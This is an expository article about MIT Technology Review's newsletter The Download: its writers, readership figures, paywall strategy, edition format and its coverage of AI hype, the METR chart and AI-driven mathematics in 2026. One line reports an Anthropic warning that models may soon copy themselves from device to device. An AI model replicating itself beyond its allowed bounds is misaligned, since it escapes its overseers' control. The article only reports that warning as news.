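# The Download: MIT Technology Review's daily newsletter and its coverage of AI

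## What The Download is, who writes it and who reads it

The Download is a free technology newsletter that MIT Technology Review, a magazine based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, emails to readers every weekday and posts on its website. Each edition combines short introductions to the magazine's own stories with links to technology news from other outlets, and much of both concerns artificial intelligence. Thomas Macaulay opened the October 22 edition of *The Download* (2026) with the standard line describing the newsletter as "a daily dose of what's going on in the world of technology."

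### The magazine

MIT Technology Review began in 1899 as a quarterly for people connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A relaunch in 1998 turned it into a magazine for the general public about new technology and the business of selling it. It now prints six issues a year, publishes online every day and runs a conference series called EmTech.

In a press release that September, MIT Technology Review (2026) called itself "an independent media company owned by MIT." On a page about its events, it describes its coverage as "independent of any influence, including our ownership by MIT." Readers have to take this largely on trust, since the magazine and its owner do a good deal together. The September press release, for example, advertised a conference on the MIT campus whose featured speakers included the chair of the university's governing board and one of its vice presidents.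 This doesn't show that MIT shapes the news pages, but the magazine is covering its owner whenever The Download promotes a story about research at MIT.

The magazine has reworded its purpose several times. In June 2018, along with a redesign under its then editor in chief, Gideon Lichfield, MIT Technology Review (2018) announced a new mission to "bring about better-informed and more conscious decisions about technology." The publisher, Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, wanted technologies to improve life for everyone, "not just the lucky few." Later in Lichfield's editorship, the staff set out a more ambitious aim on an About page from about 2020 or 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Our mission*, which was "to make technology a greater force for good" through better decisions. The goal in the September 2026 press release is plainer and more commercial. The magazine wants to become "the destination"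 for people who want to understand how technology is shaping the world.

Mission statements are weak evidence of what a newsroom does from day to day, but these show the magazine's starting assumptions. It writes for people who expect to make decisions about technology, and for most of this period it has openly said that it thinks technology can do good. MIT Technology Review put this more strongly on an older About page, which described its staff as committed to the belief that technology is "a powerful force for good in humanity."

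### The writers

The magazine does not seem to have published a launch date for The Download. The earliest firm evidence of the newsletter is a staff profile, MIT Technology Review's *Jamie Condliffe*, whose most recent listed stories date from April 2018. Condliffe was then the magazine's editor of news and commentary, had worked at New Scientist and Gizmodo, and held a doctorate in engineering science from Oxford. The job included putting the newsletter together in London "before everyone in the U.S. manages to wake up." The Download was therefore running by the spring of 2018 and may be much older.

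Email was becoming a larger part of the magazine's work at the time. The June 2018 press release mentions new newsletters on AI and robotics, blockchain, and the future of work. Much of the credit may belong to Michael Reilly, who was executive editor under Lichfield. When The Markup (2023), a technology news organization, hired Reilly some years later, it wrote that he had "pioneered the magazine's newsletter operation." But employers tend to praise new hires in such announcements, and this one gives no dates.

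Charlotte Jee is the next writer on record. According to a speaker biography, MIT Technology Review's *Charlotte Jee*, she wrote The Download while working as a news reporter, a job she held for several years before becoming news editor. The staff list on the About page from Lichfield's time also lists her as a news reporter.

Rhiannon Williams joined in March 2022, according to Roush's *MIT Tech Review hires Williams as a reporter* (2022). She had been technology correspondent at the i, a British national newspaper, and before that a technology reporter at the Telegraph. She too combined the newsletter with news reporting. Her SXSW London conference profile, *Rhiannon Williams*, calls The Download "the only newsletter in tech you need to read every day," which is advertising copy but gives a fair idea of the ambition. MIT Technology Review still named her as the newsletter's writer in 2025,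 and the masthead of its January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), lists her as a news reporter.

By October 2026, Thomas Macaulay had the byline. He had been managing editor of The Next Web, where he led its coverage of European technology, and had worked in technology journalism for a decade, according to SXSW London's profile *Thomas Macaulay*. The profile dates from 2025, so he took over The Download within the following year or so. The magazine seems not to have announced this handover or the earlier ones, and they can be dated only roughly.

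Condliffe wrote The Download in London, where the time difference helps. The newsletter goes out at 8am Eastern time, which is 1pm in Britain for most of the year, so a writer there has a full working morning to read and select from the overnight news before American readers start work. Niall Firth, the executive editor who runs the newsroom, also works in London, according to MIT Technology Review's *Niall Firth*.

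### The readers

The best audience figures come from the magazine's entry for the 2025 Online Journalism Awards, in which MIT Technology Review (2025) called The Download its "flagship and most-read" newsletter, with nearly 250,000 recipients and an open rate of 38%. The magazine reported these numbers itself, in a bid for a prize, and cited no outside audit. The magazine's total circulation was about 209,000 in early 2025, so if the entry is right, the free newsletter reaches more addresses than the magazine does.

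An open rate is the share of delivered emails that the sender's software records as opened. Here it works out to roughly 95,000 opens a day. The software normally records an open when the recipient's mail program fetches an invisible image from the sender's server. Some mail programs block images, so a person can read an entire edition without being counted. Others load images in advance, as Apple's has been able to do since 2021, so an email that nobody looked at can count as opened. Even an accurate count would not distinguish someone who glances at the first headline from someone who reads to the end.

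The open rate also depends on which addresses a publisher keeps, because deleting dormant ones raises it without adding readers. The Rundown AI, a commercial publisher of AI newsletters, tells advertisers that it cleans its lists every week and has an average open rate of 55%. Its click rate, which usually means the share of recipients who follow a link, is 2.5%. If both percentages have the same base, that is about 22 recorded opens for every click.

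MIT Technology Review left click rates out of its award entry, although it can calculate them. The links to its own stories in the October 22 edition carry tags that identify The Download as the source of the visit and include a field for the recipient's subscription type. A low click rate would not necessarily be a bad sign, because the summaries are meant to let people keep up with the day's technology news in a few minutes, and readers can do that without clicking on anything.

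It is hard to tell whether the audience is growing, because no figure for The Download alone seems to be public for the years before 2025 or for 2026. In its entry for the same awards two years earlier, MIT Technology Review (2023) claimed almost 400,000 subscribed readers for its five weekly single-subject newsletters. That total excludes The Download and may count the same person several times.

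Even less is known about who these readers are. On its older About page, the magazine describes its audience as "business and thought leaders, innovators and early adopters, entrepreneurs and investors," along with all of MIT's alumni. The same page invites companies to advertise, so this probably describes the audience the magazine would like to offer advertisers. There is firmer evidence for the alumni, since MIT Technology Review lists The Download among the benefits of the subscription it offers them.

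The writing suggests a wider readership. One edition of MIT Technology Review's *The Download* opened with AI agents, which are AI systems that can answer questions and also carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. The newsletter called this "a buzzy term" and explained it in a single sentence. A curious general reader might need that explanation more than an investor in AI companies would.

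### What the newsletter does for the business

The Download is free to anyone who signs up with an email address. MIT Technology Review has changed which of its newsletters require a paid subscription over the years. A subscription page from December 2020 listed The Download among the benefits of a $50-a-year digital subscription, but it labeled the magazine's weekly AI newsletter "subscriber only" and not The Download, which was apparently also available for free. The newsletter now reserved for paying subscribers is The Debrief, by the current editor in chief, Mat Honan, according to his *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*.

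MIT Technology Review charges readers on its website. At one time, according to its page *How Can We Help?*, anyone could read three articles a month before having to pay, and the site blocked private browsing because it made the articles impossible to count. *How MIT maximizes editorial value with newsletters* (Thorpe, 2025), an article for the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next based on an interview with Firth, reports that by April 2025 about a third of the magazine's stories were behind a hard paywall, which blocks anyone without a subscription.

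The change means that a link in The Download may now lead to a locked page. Of the three items at the top of the October 22 edition, the first introduced a print magazine story that only subscribers could read in full, and the third advertised a recorded conversation that only subscribers could watch. The second was free to read and came with an invitation to sign up for the magazine's climate newsletter.

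Firth told Thorpe how the magazine finds newsletter subscribers. Its web stories carry sign-up boxes matched to their subject. At its conferences, large boards in the lobby show a QR code for each newsletter, tagged so that staff can see which event a new reader came from, and people who register for an event get an email about the newsletters. On Instagram, the magazine sometimes opens a locked story to anyone who joins a related list. In 2024 it tested a box that pops up when a visitor seems about to leave the site, which brought in 4,000 sign-ups. It has also swapped advertisements with Axios and Semafor, two news companies with large newsletter audiences, so that each publisher promotes the other to people who already read news by email. Firth was talking mostly about the single-subject newsletters, and it is unclear how many subscribers these methods bring to The Download.

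The magazine puts in all this effort because people who have signed up to a newsletter are "two or three times more likely to become a subscriber," according to Firth in the same interview. The newsletters may well cause some of those subscriptions, but the figure cannot show this, because people who hand over an email address are likely to be keener on the magazine to begin with.

A made-up example shows how large a difference this alone could make. Suppose 10,000 people visit the site, of whom 1,000 are keen and 9,000 casual. Five percent of the keen visitors and 1% of the casual ones will subscribe, whether or not they get the newsletter. If 500 people from each group sign up for it, 30 of the 1,000 newsletter readers will subscribe (25 keen and 5 casual), or 3%. Among the other 9,000 visitors, 110 will subscribe, or about 1.2%. The newsletter readers are about two and a half times as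 likely to subscribe, which is within Firth's range, even though the newsletter had no effect.

It is also unclear whom Firth is comparing newsletter readers with. An advantage of "two or three times" would be modest if the comparison is with everyone who reaches the site from a search engine, but impressive if it is with regular visitors. The magazine could test whether the newsletter leads people to subscribe by showing the sign-up box to a random half of its visitors and later comparing how many subscriptions each half has bought. Firth did not mention any such experiment. The magazine does seem to believe that the newsletter has this effect, given how often a single edition asks the reader to subscribe.

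The Download both reports news and promotes the magazine's own work. The items at the top are there partly because the magazine published them and would like people to pay for more. They are also very short, often only a few sentences, so how readers understand a story depends a lot on what the writer puts first, which words they use and whose view they include.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do whatever people can do, and several leading AI companies have made building it their stated goal. In a November 2025 social media post promoting one of its own stories, MIT Technology Review (2025) called the idea "a myth that persists for many of the same reasons conspiracies do." Someone who saw only the post would have read this judgment without the argument for it.

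## How an edition is put together, and what the AI reporters supply

An edition opens with the magazine's own stories, often introduced in their writers' own words. It then links to other outlets in a numbered list called the must-reads and ends with some lighter material. The edition of Thursday, October 22, 2026, is fairly typical.

### The top of the October 22 edition

MIT Technology Review ran the edition under the headline "The Download: computing's next leap and permafrost's climate threat," followed by the line "Plus: AI has uncovered a decade-old flaw threatening much of the web." The headline covers the top two of the magazine's own stories, and the "Plus" line covers the leading must-read. The magazine also puts the "Plus" line in the web page's code as the description that search engines and social networks can show next to a link. Someone might therefore see the AI story featured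 before opening the page, even though the headline doesn't mention AI.

The item on computing is credited to Volkan Gurses. It begins with a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that no physical law prevents anyone from writing the whole *Encyclopædia Britannica* on the head of a pin. For decades afterward, engineers kept shrinking transistors, the switches inside computer chips. That progress has stalled, according to Gurses, and the industry increasingly relies on bigger data centers instead. Physics still leaves plenty of room for improvement, but readers have to follow a link to the paywalled article, dated October 19, to learn what researchers are trying. The item also links to the article's print issue and to its series, *MIT Technology Review Explains*.

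Casey Crownhart, who covers climate and energy, wrote the permafrost item in the first person and admits to having known little about the subject. James Temple, a colleague, had just traveled by helicopter into Alaska's forests to report on fires that threaten the frozen soil. The magazine published stories from that trip on October 19 and 20. Crownhart's October 22 article, from the magazine's weekly climate newsletter, The Spark, draws three lessons from them.

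The last of the magazine's own items has no byline. It promotes a recorded interview from Roundtables, a series of online events for subscribers, between James O'Donnell, who covers AI for the magazine, and Samuel King, a PhD student at Stanford. In 2025 King used a generative AI model to propose genetic blueprints for microscopic viruses. The item contains the question of whether AI can design new life forms, followed by the caution that King's work "isn't yet an example of AI-generated life, but that could be next." The caution is useful, but "that could be next" is a large claim, and the item includes no support for it.

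### The must-reads and the closing items

Macaulay introduces the must-reads in the first person and reports having "combed the internet" for the day's best technology stories. Each has a number, a bold headline and a very short summary, followed by a link with the outlet's name. A dollar sign beside the name means the outlet may charge for access. Related links appear underneath, each with a plus sign and usually its own sentence.

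The leading must-read on October 22 was about PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Its headline repeated the "Plus" line, and the summary added only that AI had found flaws in PHP. The link to Reuters had a dollar sign. A line below it said that governments were urging website owners to patch PHP or take their sites offline, and linked to the BBC without a dollar sign. Linking to a second outlet gives readers more of the story and gives those without a Reuters subscription something they can open.

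Macaulay seems to have changed the emphasis of the Reuters story. A news story's web address is usually a shortened form of its headline, and the Reuters address is about an EU agency's warning that websites might have to go offline while PHP's developers prepared patches. Macaulay put AI's part in finding the flaw first, which is compatible with the Reuters version but shifts the focus from the danger to websites to what AI can now do.

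The newsletter returned to PHP the next day. Newsroom America, a website that condenses other outlets' stories, summarized the October 23 edition in *MIT Technology Review weighs six long-promised technologies* (2026). By then NBC News was reporting no successful attacks, and experts were calling the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Anyone who read only the October 22 edition would have been more alarmed than someone who read both. Readers probably often miss follow-ups like this, since on a typical day well under half of the recipients are recorded as opening the email.

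The October 23 edition also had longer stacks of links. One concerned Warhound, a startup founded by the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey that plans to genetically enhance military dogs. Wired reported the plan, TechCrunch reported the $200 million in funding, and Bloomberg reported that Colossal Biosciences would help to clone and edit the dogs. Another stack paired two conflicting accounts. President Trump said that Elon Musk had restored Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network, while President Zelensky said that speeds were still capped. The newsletter's writer does no original reporting for these entries, but readers can learn more from well-chosen links than from any one of the articles.

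The magazine described the rest of the format in its 2025 award entry, when Rhiannon Williams was writing the newsletter. After the must-reads came a quote of the day, a story from the archives and a list of four "Nice Things," which MIT Technology Review called "ever-popular." The archive story gives the magazine's longer journalism another chance to find readers. Thorpe describes it more narrowly, as a feature from the past year.

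### How much of an edition is about AI

The amount of AI in The Download varies a lot from day to day. Newsroom America's summary of the October 13 edition, *MIT Technology Review Reports on Open AI Debate, Geothermal Milestone* (2026), covers nine stories, and four of them are mainly about AI:

- the debate over whether companies should let anyone download their most advanced models
- a group of new models from Meta
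- a warning from the AI company Anthropic that models may soon be able to copy themselves from device to device
- a police tool that matches photos of rooms to Airbnb and Zillow listings

The summary of the October 23 edition covers eleven stories, none of them mainly about AI. The top item is about six technologies that people have long predicted would arrive soon, such as exercise in a pill and nuclear-powered spaceships. The others include stories about a cancer vaccine, gene editing and a documentary on Elizabeth Holmes, the disgraced biotech executive.

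These counts depend on what qualifies as an AI story. The October 13 count rises to five of nine if it includes a piece on Fervo Energy, a geothermal company betting that AI's demand for power will help it grow. The October 23 edition had two stories about Google's data centers and the follow-up on the PHP flaws that AI had found, so a generous count would be three of eleven. On October 22, AI was the main subject of one of the magazine's three items and of the leading must-read.

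Newsroom America may have left some items out of its summaries, so the true counts could be different. Editions from two weeks of one month also can't establish what share of The Download is usually about AI. They do show that it isn't just an AI newsletter, since the magazine sent out an edition with little or no AI news.

### The AI desk

A small group writes most of the magazine's own AI stories. MIT Technology Review's masthead for January/February 2026 lists three journalists with AI in their job titles: Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor for AI; James O'Donnell, senior reporter covering AI and hardware; and Grace Huckins, AI reporter. Caiwei Chen, who covers China, may well write about AI too. Heaven has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and was chief technology editor at New Scientist, according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Douglas Heaven*.

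Some of the masthead is out of date. It predates Macaulay's byline on The Download and lists an interim director of print, although Newsroom America reported in *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor, Previews "Impossible Ideas" Issue* (2026) that a new print editor arrived in the spring. O'Donnell was still covering AI in October as a "senior AI reporter," according to The Download.

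Much of the magazine's writing about AI comes from outside this group, so an AI story at the top of The Download may have had little input from the AI desk. For the January/February issue, Heaven wrote an explainer on how AI generates videos, a column about people who hype AI, and a feature on scientists who study language models as if they were aliens. But Edd Gent, who is not on the masthead, wrote the feature on AI coding tools. David Rotman, the editor at large, covered startups that use AI to look for new materials, and Becky Ferreira, another outside contributor, reviewed four books about AI therapy.

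The desk's regular outlet is The Algorithm, a Monday beat newsletter that O'Donnell was leading in 2025. Each issue starts with an essay of around 700 words, which might be a scoop, an analysis or background to a bigger story. The second half contains links, short updates, and promotions for subscriptions and events. Firth told Thorpe that the writers of the beat newsletters should be "like your smart friend," explaining what matters and what the reader can ignore. MIT Technology Review cites debates over the definition of AGI as an example of a subject O'Donnell had covered. It reports an average open rate of 44% for The Algorithm, somewhat higher than The Download's.

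The magazine also uses the newsletters' names in print, which can be confusing. The January/February issue has a column by Heaven called The Algorithm. The issue's opening section is called The Download and has short pieces on subjects such as paint that cools buildings and predictions in *The Simpsons*.

In October 2024 the magazine launched Intro to AI, a free email course that drew on the whole AI team. Each installment promoted The Algorithm, so the course was also a way to find regular readers. Thorpe, citing the publisher's figures, reports that by April 2025 it had attracted 17,000 subscribers and had an average open rate of 57%. Thorpe describes a six-week series, while the award entry describes a five-part one. The open rate is high, but it is not a fair benchmark for a newsletter that arrives every weekday for years, because everyone on the list had recently asked for a short course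 on one subject. The magazine says the course's popularity has encouraged it to write more explanatory pieces about AI.

The journalists who cover AI also answer readers directly. In September 2026, an online event for subscribers on whether AI could wipe out humanity drew more questions than they could answer in 30 minutes. They answered some of the rest in an article, which the magazine's Japanese edition, MITテクノロジーレビュー, published in translation as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026) ("Will AI destroy humanity?").

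### How a reporter's story reaches The Download

The magazine publishes the essays in its beat newsletters by email first. Writers produce them "from scratch every week," Firth told Thorpe, and the magazine posts each one on its website the next day, with a note that newsletter subscribers received it first. The staff then promote it like any other story. Firth said that some of these essays do as well on the site as articles written for the web, or better. The essays can also use reporting that would otherwise go unused. For example, a researcher quoted in one line of a long feature might merit a full interview in the newsletter.

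Crownhart's permafrost essay seems to have taken this route. The Spark goes out on Wednesdays, so subscribers would have received the essay on October 21. The website version is dated the next day, and The Download introduced it to a much larger audience that morning. On the same schedule, an essay in The Algorithm would go out by email on Monday and appear on the website on Tuesday, when The Download could pick it up.

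The magazine's article about open-weight models may have followed that path. It appeared on Tuesday, October 13, which fits The Algorithm's schedule but doesn't prove that the article began there. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Newsroom America posted a summary of the article, titled *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), at 6am Eastern time, and a summary of that day's edition of The Download two hours later.

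Comparing the two summaries suggests what readers lose when a story is cut to a few sentences. The article starts from a report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. It notes that the fight over open models involves substantial commercial interests and sets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, against Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It also says the most capable models are all closed but open ones trail by only a few months, and it looks for a middle ground between the two camps.

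The summary of The Download keeps Anthropic's warning and the basic argument on each side: people can misuse open models, but openness can also stop a handful of companies from controlling the technology. The summary does not mention the commercial interests, the size of the gap or the middle ground. If The Download left these out too, its readers were warned about a free model without being reminded that Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Newsroom America could equally have left them out when summarizing the newsletter, and the summary alone is not enough to tell.

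Several people therefore share responsibility for how The Download presents AI. Reporters choose whom to interview and what to conclude, and some of their own phrasing reaches the email, as Crownhart's did. The newsletter's writer has the most freedom in the must-reads, choosing, ordering and summarizing the stories. The writer used that freedom in putting AI at the front of the PHP story, and there is no sign that the AI desk was involved. Mat Honan is above them all and directs the newsletters, the website and the print magazine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mat Honan*.

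It is less clear who picks the magazine's own stories for the top of an edition, but some are planned around the print magazine. The Gurses article on October 22 and the six technologies on October 23 both came from the new print issue, whose theme was impossible ideas. The October 23 edition also announced that The Download would cover each of the six technologies over the following days, so some of the space at the top of those editions was already taken.

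## AI progress: from chatbot search to the hype correction

Since chatbots became popular, The Download has repeatedly promoted stories with warnings to expect less of AI than its makers promise. Some of those warnings have proved much more accurate than others.

### Chatbot search, February 2023

The February 14, 2023, edition came out a week after Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The top item was "Why you shouldn't trust AI search engines" by Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote The Algorithm at the time. February 14 was a Tuesday, so the essay had, as usual, run in Monday's beat newsletter before appearing in The Download.

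The item described language models as "simply not ready to be used like this at this scale." MIT Technology Review added that the models "have no knowledge of what the sentences they spew actually mean," which made it "incredibly dangerous" to combine them with search. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. A conventional search engine makes mistakes too, but it gives people a list of pages to judge for themselves.

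The evidence was limited, but it supported the right conclusion. *Why You Should Not Trust AI Search Engines* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reported that Bing had given some users wrong answers, including conspiracy theories. Google had made a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, and the company's market value fell by $100 billion. The fall shows how nervous investors were, but neither story shows how often the chatbots were wrong. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to a more careful test by Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, who had asked Bing about current news. Diakopoulos found important errors in confident answers, such as the wrong date for a train derailment in Ohio.

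The warning about accuracy held up for at least two years. In March, Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia University study in which AI search engines were confidently wrong about their sources. That same month, Google extended its AI-written search summaries to more people, including teenagers, and began testing a search mode that used only AI. Heikkilä was right that the technology was unreliable, but companies released it to a mass audience anyway. A wrong date misleads people whether or not the model understands it, so the case against AI search never depended on the much older philosophical question of whether a model "knows" what its sentences mean.

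### The Hype Correction package, December 2025

By the end of 2025 the magazine had extended this caution to the whole industry. In the opening essay of Hype Correction, which the blogger JL (2025) reposted in *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025*, Will Douglas Heaven complained that the heads of the top AI companies had "made promises they couldn't keep," for example that generative AI would replace white-collar workers. He offered four correctives: large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are only part of AI; AI is no quick fix for a business; the boom may be a bubble, but bubbles differ in what they leave behind; and ChatGPT is one step in a research effort that began in the 1950s.

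The best-known figure in the essay came from a July 2025 study by MIT researchers, which found that 95% of businesses that had tried AI got no value from it. Heaven cited the figure but criticized how the researchers had reached it. They counted a custom AI system as a failure if the company had not moved it past the pilot stage after six months. They also left out the value of ordinary chatbots that employees used on their own accounts, although they found such use at around 90% of the companies they surveyed. Because MIT owns the magazine, Heaven's criticism is slight evidence of its editorial independence.

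Heaven was similarly careful with a second study, by researchers at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They found that AI agents working alone failed at many straightforward office tasks, but succeeded far more often when they worked with people who knew the job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Others shared Heaven's disappointment, including Newport, whose *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

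Heaven had mixed views of the technology itself. The launch of GPT-5 in August had felt like "more of the same," and the essay compared new models to new smartphones, which improve a little each year without exciting anybody. But Heaven also wrote that "AI is really good!" and rejected the idea that progress had hit a wall, citing strong models that the essay said OpenAI had released in the months before GPT-5, though one of them, the video generator Sora 2, came out after it. The smartphone comparison came at an awkward time, because xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released leading models within 25 days that November and December, as EnterpriseAM noted in its review of the year.

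The essay was most balanced on whether AI is a bubble. The housing bubble that burst in 2008 left little except debt and overpriced property, while the dot-com bubble left the internet's cables and a few companies that later became giants. Heaven saw "no real business model for LLMs right now" and worried about circular deals in which Nvidia paid OpenAI, which paid Nvidia. But the essay quoted an investor who argued that creditworthy customers had already agreed to pay for most of the new data centers.

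These qualifications are easy to lose in a summary. JL's summary above the repost keeps the claims that business uptake is stalling and that AI "cannot replace humans," but drops all of the praise and Heaven's warning that the pendulum can swing too far toward "anti-hype." Anyone who summarizes the essay in a few sentences, as The Download's writer must, also has to choose what to leave out.

The rest of the package included James O'Donnell's study of Altman's public statements, an explainer on bubbles by Alex Heath, and a story on AI doomers. Edd Gent asked whether coding tools make developers more productive, and Michelle Kim explained why a chatbot that passes the bar exam still can't replace a lawyer. The Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction* page lists the package as a finalist for AI reporting by a medium-sized newsroom. In the entry, the magazine says that it coined the package's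 title and that Heaven's essay avoided "scaremongering and boosterism." That description of the essay is fair, though the package's title already implies that AI was overhyped.

Another edition that December covered the disagreement at greater length. It promoted the State of AI, a series the magazine produced with the Financial Times, and presented two forecasts. One is that AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The other treats AI as a "normal technology," a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that inventions can come quickly while people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Both camps could accept the same test results, because they mainly disagree about how fast a capable system spreads through an economy. Those who expect upheaval reply that AI may speed up its own development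 and take over some of the work that usually slows adoption.

### The "most misunderstood" graph, early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart that often comes up in arguments about the pace of AI. In early 2026, The Download promoted a story by Grace Huckins that called it the most misunderstood graph in AI.

The chart shows each model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

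Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + *t*/4). The model then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its time horizon is four hours. METR's fitted curves have the same general shape, though their steepness varies.

Huckins explained how people misread this. A four-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for four hours, since it may finish the task in minutes. Nor does it mean the model can do half of everything a person does in an afternoon, because the tasks mostly involve coding. The estimates are also very uncertain. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours, with a range from less than two hours to more than twenty. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph."

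That remark reached a wider audience when the journalist Derek Thompson quoted it in an article on myths about the chart. Thompson concluded that AI's future would probably be more chaotic than skeptics believe and less important to the economy than most boosters predict.

The 50% threshold is also a problem because the success rate people need depends on how they use the output. As the discussion around Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* showed, a 50% success rate may be extremely useful to a programmer who checks everything and throws away the failures, but a company that sends the output straight to customers might need between 95% and 99.9%. The model in the example above would reach 95% only on tasks that take people about 13 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes.

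Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raised a tougher objection, about the tasks themselves. In its original study, METR scored how "messy" each task was, meaning how much it had the complications of real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The article argued that this could have been the headline result, in which case the chart would have had far less influence.

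More recent results have weakened the objection but not removed it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but no plausible adjustment would make this a plateau. METR also found that models were improving on hard-to-score work and usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization.

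Huckins's story has therefore held up well as a guide to reading the chart. It would be a poor reason to ignore it.

### Ten things, a malaise and a joke chart

In April 2026 the magazine began a new annual list, 10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now. MIT Technology Review (2026) billed it as a "definitive guide" and modeled it on the 10 Breakthrough Technologies, the general list it has published for years. Executive editors Amy Nordrum and Niall Firth presented it at the EmTech AI conference on the MIT campus.

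The new list is broader than the one it was modeled on. Its entries include teams of cooperating AI agents, the collection of human movements to train humanoid robots, and improvements to LLMs, according to AESOP Academy (2026). The editors also chose AI-assisted scams and deepfakes used as weapons. TechTarget, whose reporter attended the session, also mentions China's boom in open-source AI and "AI malaise," a public mood, so the list covers people's reactions to AI as well as technical advances.

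The Download devoted an edition to the malaise in May and returned to the theme in the autumn. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the October 5 edition described a "love/hate" mood in which more people now expect AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, yet its use keeps rising. The magazine blamed hype and products that people can't avoid.

The story behind that edition has better evidence than the word "malaise" suggests. It draws on Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, according to the translation in MITテクノロジーレビュー. Half now use chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023. But 71% would oppose an AI data center in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. People can clearly dislike AI and still find it useful, and some of the hostility may be aimed more at the companies and their buildings than at the chatbots.

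The AI Hype Index, a recurring feature, covers the same mixture with humor. It places recent AI stories on a chart with two axes, one from hype to reality and the other from doom to utopia. MIT Technology Review calls it a "highly subjective take on the latest buzz about AI." The January/February 2026 version included the news that benchmarks oversell AI models, with the comment "Color us shocked!" It also included a Russian humanoid robot that fell on its face at its debut, AI models that can't tell the time, and startups that hope to predict heart attacks.

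The index has no published scoring method and isn't a measurement, but it does show the newsroom's instincts. One entry, "AGI has all the hallmarks of a conspiracy theory," stated the magazine's argument even more briefly than its November 2025 social media post had.

### How the skepticism has held up

The magazine's doubts about business value have held up reasonably well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50%, software development productivity by 26% and customer support productivity by about 15%. The gains were smaller in work that needs deeper reasoning, and there were signs that heavy reliance on AI slows learning. These results are much better than the 95% failure rate implied, but they fit Heaven's reading of that figure, which was that people were finding uses for AI even as formal projects stalled.

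The claim that there is no real business model looks weaker now. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The company still made an operating loss, so Heaven's question about whether the industry will earn back what it has spent remains open.

Skepticism about what models can do has held up worst, most clearly in mathematics. In the January/February 2026 issue, Heaven wrote a column about a blunder from the previous October. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had announced that two mathematicians used GPT-5 to solve 10 unsolved problems from Paul Erdős's list. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." Bloom listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people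 had already published.

Heaven had the facts right and credited the model with an impressive literature search. Within a year, however, AI was also discovering new mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

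Heaven's column also quoted François Charton, a researcher at the startup Axiom Math, who complained of a "tendency to overdo everything" on social media. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced that dozens of its AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

The magazine was still publishing strong skepticism that autumn. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, it ran an opinion piece by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, who called the summer's claimed breakthroughs hype. According to the version in MITテクノロジーレビュー, the Japanese edition, they argued that the mathematical results proved less novel once experts had examined them. It is fair to question their novelty, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes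 method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. But a dispute over credit doesn't change what the agents proved, and the results of the following months made it much harder to dismiss the breakthroughs as hype. The Japanese edition placed a three-point summary above the piece, credited as "summarized by Claude 3."

The claims about AGI are the hardest to check. Heaven wrote that it had "become obvious" that LLMs are "not the doorway" to AGI. The main support was an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued that models generalize far worse than people do. Sutskever is a serious authority, but he runs a rival to OpenAI, and one researcher's view can't make such a claim obvious. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the matter either, since a system could be very good at problems with checkable answers and still struggle with much of what people do.

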